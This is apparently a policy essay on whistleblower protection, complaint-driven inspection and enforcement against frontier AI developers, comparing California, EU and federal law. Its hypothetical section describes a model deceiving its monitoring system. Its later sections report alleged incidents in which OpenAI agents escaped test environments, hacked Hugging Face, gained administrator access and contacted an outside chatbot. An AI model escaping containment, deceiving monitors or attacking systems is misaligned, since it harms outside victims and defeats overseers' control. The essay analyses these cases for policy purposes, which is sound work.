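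LawAI also criticises the official channels for not requiring confidentiality, though California's rules are somewhat better. SB 53 lets covered employees use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. Existing law requires the attorney general to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators. SB 53 also exempts these reports from public-records requests. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of them, which should give outsiders their first idea of how many people use the law.

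### What a punished employee can get

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than most wrongs. The employee has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps an employee whose employer says it dismissed her for mishandling secrets.

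She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The court must consider whether the punishment would frighten her colleagues into silence, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

LawAI puts the official fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of SB 53 can cost a large developer up to $1 million each. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company with billions in revenue. Such a company has more to fear from an employee's lawsuit, because the damages could be large and it would have to hand over internal documents.

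### Did late changes make the law too narrow?

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and employees in any job. In early September 2025, shortly before the final vote, amendments narrowed the protection to safety staff. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, this removed protection from outside red-teamers and auditors.

Critics have a good case that the law is narrower than others. The Public Press compared it with federal rules for the aviation, car and rail industries, which protect employees and contractors who report safety hazards whether or not anyone has broken a law. The experts Governor Newsom appointed to advise on AI had recommended covering contractors and third parties as well. When the newspaper asked Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, to explain the late amendments, he said he couldn't recall the details.

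Supporters of a narrow law worry about trade secrets and unfair accusations. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that if too many people had protection, the number who might use it unfairly against companies "goes really high". Trade associations went further and argued that California's existing law was enough. They said people in research can disagree a lot about what counts as a risk, so employees and companies need a clear standard, such as a breach of the law, rather than a "substantial danger".

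The requirement for a *specific* danger already addresses most of the worry that staff will report disagreements with company strategy as dangers. The worry is reasonable, because hundreds of staff at one developer have petitioned for slower AI development. A law that let each of them report the company's whole strategy as a danger would swamp the officials who read the reports.

Concern about exposing secrets is a weaker reason to exclude people from protection. SB 53 protects reports only to officials and to people inside the company, and it keeps those reports out of public records. A contractor who can already see a secret doesn't put it at much greater risk by telling the attorney general. Limiting who can receive reports protects secrets with fairly little harm to safety. It is more harmful to limit who can make them, because the person who notices a danger may not work on the safety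 team.

### The EU's broader protection

The EU Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers many more people. Besides employees, it protects self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, volunteers, job applicants and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report, which could matter in an industry where couples often work for the same few companies.

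The AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of the Act, and this protection took effect on 2 August 2026. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when she reported it. She can report a breach that has happened or is very likely to.

The Directive protects reports of breaches, as California's older law does, but this is less of a limitation in Europe because the AI Act gives providers of the most capable models a general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that knows about a serious danger and does nothing has probably broken that duty. A European employee therefore doesn't have to estimate how many people the danger is likely to kill, but she does have to connect it to something the Act requires, which can be hard when there is no agreed way to measure the risk.

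A whistleblower can report through the company's internal channel or to an outside authority. The European Commission's AI Office launched an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange encrypted messages with the Office afterwards. The tool opened more than eight months before the EU Whistleblower Directive covered AI Act breaches, so the Directive protected early users only if their reports also concerned an area it already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

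Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove it had another good reason for its actions. Public disclosure can also qualify for protection, which is the biggest difference from California. An employee can go to the press if she has told an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go straight to the press if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the problem.

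Anyone can send the AI Office a message, but the Directive's protection is harder to use from San Francisco because it works through the national laws of EU countries. An engineer in Dublin can ask an Irish court for help, but European courts may be unable to get a colleague in California her job back if she sends the same message. SB 53 also doesn't list European agencies among the recipients of protected reports.

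### The federal bill and newer state laws

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill most of the gaps in California's law. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, with no minimum size for the company or the model. They could report breaches of federal law and failures to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, the kind of problem Leopold Aschenbrenner says he raised at OpenAI.

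Whistleblowers may report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company with the power to act. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back and double her lost pay, with interest. Companies couldn't take these rights away by contract.

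Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions. Its lead sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

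Another federal bill could weaken California's protection. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that a June 2026 House draft combined whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies develop models. Its drafters then split it into separate bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to co-author Lori Trahan's office, as cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

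Trahan has since been reworking the bill so that it would override only less strict state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays this from Politico and adds that her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes. If Congress replaced SB 53 without protecting reports of dangers that break no law, safety staff in California would lose that protection, though section 1102.5 would still cover reports that a company had broken the new federal rules.

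New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies on the state's existing labour law to protect whistleblowers. That law is broader than SB 53 because it protects independent contractors as well as employees and covers any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Whistleblowers usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to an authority. Since 2025, Illinois has also protected employees who report such dangers, under a law that applies to every industry.

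### Four people who learn the same fact

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco discovers that an unreleased model has been deceiving its monitoring system during ordinary internal use, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Managers decide to tell nobody, but a safety researcher, an infrastructure engineer, a contract red-teamer and an embedded evaluator from a nonprofit all find out.

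The date matters because the company has 15 days to report the incident to the state. On day 5 it may not have broken any law, but by day 20 it has missed the deadline. The EU column applies if the four do the same jobs at an office in an EU country and the danger points to a breach of the AI Act.

| Who tells a regulator | California, day 5 | California, day 20 | Federal bill, if Congress passed it | EU |
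|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Infrastructure engineer | Probably not protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Contract red-teamer | Not protected | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| Embedded evaluator | Not protected against the developer | Not protected against the developer | Probably not protected against the developer | Probably protected |
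| **Any of them, telling a journalist instead** | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | Protected only if an authority has failed to act, the danger is imminent or obvious, or telling an authority looks futile or unsafe |

On day 5 the engineer knows exactly what the researcher knows, but she may have no protection because risk isn't part of her job. Two weeks later, she would be protected if she reported the missed deadline. A good lawyer would look for an earlier breach, such as a false public claim by the company that its monitoring works. A colleague in New York could report the danger with protection on day 5, if they had first tried to raise it with the company.

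The red-teamer might persuade a California court that he is really an employee, especially if he works full-time for one company on a long contract. He would have to win that argument before the court considered whether the company had punished him.

The evaluator is harder to protect because the developer doesn't employ her. The federal bill defines an "employer" as whoever pays a person for her work, here the nonprofit. The bill would stop the nonprofit from dismissing her, but the developer could still end the nonprofit's access or refuse to have her back. The EU Directive deals with this better because it also protects organisations connected with a whistleblower through work. Under the Directive, cancelling a contract can count as retaliation, although no court has yet applied this to an unpaid AI evaluator.

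All four have one useful protection under American law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 bars trade-secret claims against anyone who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. It also covers contractors and evaluators, but it doesn't protect anyone from being fired, and it may not help on day 5, when there is no breach to report.

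Developers could close the gap in evaluators' legal protection by promising in access agreements not to sue evaluators, or end their access, for making an honest report to a regulator. A developer that intends to cooperate with regulators would give up almost nothing by making this promise.

### Do rewards and protection work?

The best-known evidence on rewards comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. They credited employees with about 17% of detections, auditors with 10% and the SEC with 7%.

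"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" uses the False Claims Act to test whether money matters to whistleblowers. The act lets a whistleblower sue a company that has cheated the federal government and keep part of what the government recovers, usually 15–30%. Health-care frauds often qualify because the government pays for a lot of health care. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds but only 14% of those in industries where such rewards were unavailable.

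Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also includes only exposed frauds. In a 2024 paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the same economists estimated that only about a third of frauds are exposed. They compared Arthur Andersen's former clients, whose new auditors gave them extra scrutiny, with other companies.

Later studies used better comparisons and also found that rewards work. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 created an SEC programme that pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies whose staff could already earn similar ones under state laws. Accounting fraud became about 12–22% less likely at the newly exposed companies.

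Rewards under the False Claims Act don't seem to attract mainly worthless accusations, although that is a risk of offering them. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied court rulings that made these rewards more or less attractive in different parts of the United States. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, but the government also joined a larger share of them and more ended in settlements, both signs that the claims had merit.

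The evidence on legal protection is much less encouraging. Of the whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues could identify, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Moberly (2007) examined more than 700 decisions on retaliation complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Employees won only 3.6% of cases at the initial stage and 6.5% of those that went to a hearing. Many lost on legal technicalities, including whether the law covered them.

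Some of those complaints were surely weak. In 2024 the Supreme Court also made such cases easier to win by ruling that employees don't have to prove the company meant to retaliate. Still, the federal AI bill would send complaints through the same department under similar rules. Moberly's results are a reason to define simply who qualifies, which SB 53 doesn't do.

### Why rewards fit AI risks poorly

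A reward programme normally pays a share of the money the government collects from a company that broke the law. If a dangerous model breaks no law, there is no penalty to share, so the whistleblower in the day 5 example could receive no reward even for preventing a catastrophe.

Even where there is a breach, penalties are often too small to fund a reward that would cover a whistleblower's losses. SB 53 has no reward programme, but if California paid 30% of the $1 million maximum for one violation, an engineer who had lost $2.5 million in shares would get $300,000. The AI Act allows much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A 10% share of the maximum fine on a company with €20 billion in turnover would be €60 million, but the Directive doesn't offer whistleblowers a share of such fines.

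Fraud is also easier to judge than AI risk. Investigators can compare a company's accounts with its bank records and decide whether it lied. An AI whistleblower may be warning about something that has a small chance of happening next year. If nothing happens, the warning may have been wrong, it may have led the company to fix the problem, or everyone may have been lucky. A reward programme that waited for proof would pay mainly after disasters had happened, but paying for alarming predictions would encourage people to make many of them.

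The SEC programme could still help. A developer that hides a serious danger from its investors may have committed securities fraud, even if the danger itself is lawful, and an employee who reports this could qualify for an award. This will matter more as developers sell shares to the public. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, so its interest in a dangerous model depends largely on what the company told investors about it.

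## How a complaint leads to a regulatory inspection

A whistleblower with legal protection still needs an official who will act on her report. Some authorities must respond to a complaint, while others can record it and do nothing.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a paper on how Congress supervises government agencies, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named the two main ways of looking for problems. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With a "fire alarm", it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups check what the agency does, and it steps in when somebody complains.

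McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reasons to prefer fire alarms to patrols. Legislators on patrol spend a lot of time on decisions that bother nobody, and because they check only a sample, they miss some decisions that do bother people. With fire alarms, complainants do much of the searching at their own expense. They also bring up cases that legislators hadn't thought of when writing a vague law.

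Complaints work well for regulators when the people at risk can see the danger and know who caused it, as factory workers often can. They work less well for frontier AI, because most of the people at risk have no connection to the company. OpenAI's agents used unsanctioned message boards for about two months before they attacked Hugging Face, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have complained.

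The United States has had roughly 1,850 workplace safety inspectors for about 8 million workplaces, or about 4,300 each, so they can't patrol everywhere. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could visit every one of them several times a year. It would struggle to know what to look for among millions of records, but it could learn that from a good complaint.

An incident-driven investigation can start without an employee brave enough to report a problem, but only after something has gone wrong.

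### How OSHA handles a complaint

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has handled complaints from American workers since the 1970s. Some states, including California, run their own versions of its system. Suppose a machine operator notices that someone has removed the safety guard from a metal press.

Anyone can tell OSHA about a hazard, but OSHA must inspect if a current employee or their representative signs a written complaint that gives reasonable grounds to believe there is a dangerous violation. The representative can be a union official, a lawyer, or a relative or member of the clergy who is acting for the employee. OSHA gives the employer a copy of the complaint but leaves out the employee's name if the employee asks. If OSHA finds no reasonable grounds for an inspection, it must tell the employee in writing, and the employee can ask for a review.

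OSHA can't visit everyone at once, so it ranks its work roughly in this order:

1. dangers that could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment
2. deaths and severe injuries, which employers must report within 8 or 24 hours
3. complaints from workers
4. referrals from other agencies, organisations or the media
5. scheduled inspections of dangerous industries
6. follow-up visits.

Many complaints lead to a letter instead of a visit. If the operator phones without giving her name, OSHA will usually contact the employer, describe the alleged hazard and ask for a written answer within five working days. The employer has to explain what it found and fixed. OSHA then shows her the answer if it knows how to reach her. If she still works there and can see that the press has no guard, she can say so and ask for an inspection.

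Sending a letter takes little effort, but it leaves the employer to investigate itself. The operator can check the employer's answer, which partly makes up for this. An AI regulator could easily do the same by showing a developer's reply to the engineer who complained. She may know that a monitoring tool the developer describes as running is still switched off.

OSHA visits the workplace in more serious cases. A signed complaint from a current employee can lead to a visit, as described above. Other possible triggers are an injury caused by a hazard that is still there, a report of imminent danger, an inadequate answer to OSHA's letter, and a recent history of wilful violations.

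### What happens during and after the visit

OSHA inspectors normally arrive without warning. Anyone who tips off the employer without permission can get up to six months in prison. OSHA does give notice in a few cases, for example when the employer needs to make special preparations or when notice would let it remove an imminent danger sooner.

The Supreme Court decided in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that an employer can refuse to let an inspector in without a warrant. To get one, OSHA must show either specific evidence of a violation, which usually comes from something like a complaint, or that it picked the workplace under a neutral plan, as in a patrol. American law therefore allows both approaches but doesn't let inspectors pick a company on a whim.

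Once inside, the inspector explains the reason for the visit and walks through the workplace with representatives of the employer and the employees. A complaint inspection usually focuses on the alleged hazard, but the inspector can act on other violations in plain sight. The inspector can also examine records and question workers in private. A private interview lets the operator explain, without her supervisor listening, who removed the guard. Interviewing several people also makes it harder for the employer to guess who complained.

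If the inspector finds a violation, OSHA must issue any citation within six months of when the violation occurred. The citation names the rule the employer broke and sets a date for fixing the problem. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. The employer must post the citation near the hazard, so the operator and her colleagues can see what OSHA decided.

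An employer has 15 working days to contest a citation before an independent body, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, and can then go to a federal court. Employees can challenge only the time allowed for the repair. If the employer appeals in good faith, that time doesn't start until the case ends, which can take a long time. The commission lost its quorum in April 2023 and couldn't decide appeals for more than two years.

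OSHA also can't close a dangerous workplace without a federal court order, which it can get quickly if the danger is imminent. A similar rule for AI would let a judge check a regulator's decision to stop a training run, but the judge would need to act within hours.

Federal safety law forbids the employer from punishing the operator for complaining. If it does so anyway, she has only 30 days to report it to the Labor Department, and only the department can sue on her behalf under that law. These limits make the protection against retaliation one of the weakest parts of an otherwise well-designed system.

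### Who can complain under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has several routes for complaints and alerts, but none gives an ordinary person the right to make the Commission inspect a frontier model. All the routes in the table took effect on 2 August 2026.

| Route | Who can use it | Who receives it | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act | A national market surveillance authority, which checks products on the market | The authority must take the complaint into account under its own procedures |
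| Complaint under Article 89 | A downstream provider, meaning a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model or its own | The AI Office | The Act doesn't specify |
| Alert under Article 90 | The scientific panel of independent experts | The AI Office | The Commission may use its powers to assess the matter |

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a national authority, but these authorities mainly supervise AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a national authority that receives a complaint about a model's safety testing can't investigate that testing. If the authority needs help with its own work, it can ask the Commission to use its powers.

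A complaint about a finished product may get further. The AI Office can supervise an AI system if the same company made the system and the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Someone with evidence about ChatGPT could therefore argue that the AI Office is the right authority. That argument is much harder to make about an unreleased model that runs only inside OpenAI, because the Act largely exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market.

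Article 89 lets downstream providers complain directly to the AI Office. A complaint must identify the model's provider, describe the facts and explain which rules the company thinks the provider broke. Downstream providers depend on the model, so they may notice if its documentation is wrong. But they aren't well placed to notice what happened during training and may not want to annoy their supplier.

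Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it is powerful enough to face the Act's strictest rules. The panel's members must be independent of AI providers and have the expertise to judge a technical warning. An alert must give reasons but need not prove that anyone broke the law, so it could be the best way to report a danger that no rule quite covers.

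### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can start work without a complaint. Under Article 91 it can demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Before sending a formal request, the AI Office may discuss the problem with the company in a "structured dialogue". A request must state its purpose and deadline, and a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine.

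If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

Under these powers, a provider can't simply decline a request because its contract doesn't cover it, as it can with embedded evaluators. The Commission can later require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or recall a model. However, neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions entering a provider's offices or questioning its staff in private. The AI Office may therefore have to put its questions to the company, whereas an OSHA inspector can ask a worker directly what happened to the guard on a press.

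### Who has no formal route

Employees, red-teamers, embedded evaluators and campaign groups have no right to start a case about a general-purpose model at the AI Office. They can send it information, and employees can use its whistleblowing tool, but the Act doesn't require the Office to investigate or set a deadline for an answer. Victims have no special right either. Hugging Face couldn't have complained under Article 89 just because OpenAI's agents had attacked it, though it might have qualified if it also built a product on an OpenAI model.

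People without a formal route can try to persuade someone who has one. A researcher could send a jailbreak to a member of the scientific panel, or to a company that uses the affected model. A small nonprofit might become a downstream provider by offering its own application in Europe, but nobody knows how the AI Office would treat a complaint from an organisation that did so only to complain.

The Act doesn't require the Commission to announce complaints, alerts or requests for documents, so outsiders can't easily tell how often anyone has used these routes since August 2026, or whether the AI Office prefers to settle problems through dialogue. A yearly count of complaints and requests would show whether the system works at all, and it wouldn't reveal any company's secrets.

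### How California came to investigate OpenAI

American officials have acted more publicly. After the attack on Hugging Face, attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, demanded information from OpenAI. Alabama, one of the 15, went further on 24 August by issuing a subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) said it was investigating OpenAI's alleged lack of oversight and safeguards.

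In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack. He also told a conference that month that his office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

On 30 September Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI. By then the inquiry covered other cybersecurity incidents as well as the Hugging Face attack. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported. OpenAI responded that it looked forward to giving the state information about the incident and the steps it had taken.

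An incident prompted this investigation. Hugging Face's disclosure made the attack public in July, so no employee had to complain first. Bonta's office also asked for tips from anyone with information about this or similar incidents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Insiders can therefore help widen a case that began with an incident.

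California alleges that OpenAI then obstructed the investigation. The California Attorney General's Office claims in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The office also said that OpenAI had left "detailed questions" unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

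A company must respond to a subpoena, but if the company withholds evidence, the state normally has to ask a court to enforce it. Bonta sued instead on 16 November, less than seven weeks after serving OpenAI with a subpoena. In a lawsuit, both sides can demand documents and sworn testimony, so the state may get some of the evidence it says OpenAI withheld.

### The legal grounds

Bonta filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls. The case rests on two laws much older than frontier AI.

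The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure, constantly monitored environments, but that it broke its own policies and kept testing after it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If so, the assurances could be misleading even if the company never meant its agents to attack anyone.

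The second is public nuisance law, which covers activities that interfere with the rights of a whole community. California argues that OpenAI's testing puts anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk and that the possible harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Results in such cases are hard to predict. In California, an appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against former makers of lead paint in 2017, but a judge rejected a claim against opioid manufacturers in 2021.

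The complaint's first page cites two laws, but not SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state use breaches of other laws to prove an "unlawful" practice. But SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control that hurts nobody often won't count, so the older laws are probably more useful to Bonta.

The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's testing, make it return money or profits gained through unlawful practices, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for many thousands of misleading marketing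 communications about pelvic implants. But an order to change how it tests models could easily cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

### Over 80 incidents, 27 disclosed

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

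The figure of 80 incidents comes from what OpenAI reportedly told the state and doesn't mean that its agents carried out 80 successful attacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out. Some incidents may have been minor, such as an agent that reached the internet during a test and did nothing with that access. OpenAI was also still reviewing its models' past activity and may have planned to publish more. A list of each incident's date, severity and outside victims would resolve much of the uncertainty.

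If the state's account is right, some of the incidents were clearly serious. It alleges that OpenAI's agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, and that a swarm of them gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. The company allegedly missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

California also describes an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent in a training run allegedly escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The company noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. This would be useful evidence for a regulator because it shows that OpenAI's monitoring worked but its procedure for stopping a run did not. An evaluator might otherwise treat monitoring and stopping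 a run as one problem.

The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). NPR doesn't say whether the accusation refers to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputes the state's portrayal of it as uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also complained that the state was singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the big developers share.

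He has a point about other developers, since Anthropic and Meta have also found that their models hacked into places they shouldn't have. But an official doesn't have to sue every company at once, and the attack on Hugging Face was an obvious place to start. Pointing to competitors with the same technical problem also isn't a good defence against a charge of misleading the public.

The published reports address only part of the complaint about the subpoena, because the state says it wanted details of incidents that OpenAI hadn't made public. OpenAI may have had good legal reasons to object to some requests or to redact its answers. A judge can compare the requests with the replies, which the public can't do. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

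EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of advocacy groups, has also repeatedly asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit structure. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that in 2026 the coalition asked him to look into OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras. An attorney general can generally choose which requests to pursue, while OSHA must inspect after a well-founded complaint from a worker.

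### The Midas Project's allegation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The law had been in force for about five weeks.

The Midas Project based its argument on OpenAI's own documents. OpenAI's safety framework, which SB 53 requires the company to follow, called for safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deceiving people or sabotaging work, once a model reached "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High but hadn't put those safeguards in place. The Midas Project concluded that the company had broken its framework and therefore the law.

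OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it intended to clarify it. It told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

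The wording of a company's promise should normally count against the company, since outsiders have nothing else to rely on. But OpenAI's reading has some basis, because a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to carry out a harmful plan. An investigator could check how staff interpreted the rule before the release and whether anyone objected. OpenAI would have a decent defence if staff had always read the rule as the company does now, but a poor one if they found the second condition only when the safeguards weren't ready.

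The Midas Project couldn't obtain those records or take the case to court, because only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it doesn't confirm or deny investigations. When the office sued in November, it accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own policies. But the opening pages of the lawsuit tie that accusation to the testing of dangerous models and don't mention the Midas Project.

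The small outside group behind this complaint found a possible violation within days by reading public documents carefully, but it would never have found one that OpenAI had left out of them. SB 53 also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't give that office OSHA's power to send an inspector.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

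A senior official confirmed on 30 September that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers to find out what dangers their technology poses to consumers, Singh reports in the Reuters article *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Singh describes the investigation as the first official American enforcement action to deal with rogue AI agents.

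It is less clear what started the FTC's inquiry. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, though the timing suggests the attack prompted it. If Axios is right, the FTC began with something closer to a police patrol, and the attack gave it a better idea of where to look.

The FTC can legally take either approach. It can demand evidence when it suspects a company has treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it suspects none of them of breaking the law. Such a study could ask every frontier developer how often its agents had escaped during testing and how it counted the escapes. The answers would be much easier to compare than the incidents companies choose to publish.

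FTC investigations are normally confidential until the agency files a complaint or reaches a settlement, so the public may not learn for a long time what it asked for or received. In early October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described the probe as likely to escalate. The public already knows more about California's case, because Bonta filed his allegations in open court.

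An earlier case shows how little a complainant may find out. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI over GPT-4. That July, the Washington Post reported that the agency had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records about its models' false statements and its handling of personal data. The complaint may have helped prompt the demand, or the FTC may have been planning one anyway. The FTC didn't have to tell the nonprofit which. By contrast, OSHA must give a written explanation to a worker whose signed complaint it turns down.

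## How inspection compares with evaluators and whistleblowers

Nobody has measured how well government inspection works on frontier developers, because there has been so little of it. But economists have closely studied inspections of factories and other workplaces, and some of what they learned applies to AI.

### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 others. Each comparison firm was in the same industry and region as an inspected one and had a similar number of employees.

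Injuries fell 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and injury costs fell 26%. The improvement seems to have lasted at least five years. The economists found no sign that inspections destroyed jobs or put firms out of business, although they couldn't rule out modest losses.

Ordinary inspections would have been poor evidence of whether inspecting reduces injuries, because they often follow an accident, and injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspectors also often find a firm's injury log incomplete and make the firm keep better records, so injuries can appear to rise after a visit. He and his colleagues avoided this problem by counting insurance claims.

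Cal/OSHA chose workplaces to inspect at random, but the economists didn't have the list it drew from, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor's review therefore rated the evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The department was reassured that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

The California results show that an official visit can make a firm safer even when no one has complained, and without ruining the firm. They are weak evidence of how large the effect would be at an AI developer, because the firms studied had 34 employees on average and the inspectors had detailed rules about familiar hazards. The study also couldn't be repeated on a handful of frontier developers, since a 9% change in incidents at so few companies would be indistinguishable from chance.

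Levine's warning about injury logs also applies to AI. After OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor recordkeeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled. A developer that starts recording its agents' escapes properly will also look worse at first, and a regulator that assumed escapes had become more common would be punishing the developer for reporting honestly.

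Extra inspections don't always help. The economists who ran the Gujarat audit experiment also had the regulator visit a random group of factories there more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that average emissions hardly fell. Officials already aimed their own visits at the worst polluters, so the extra visits mostly went to factories that weren't bad enough to punish. An AI regulator could visit every frontier developer, but it would face a similar problem in choosing what to examine inside each one.

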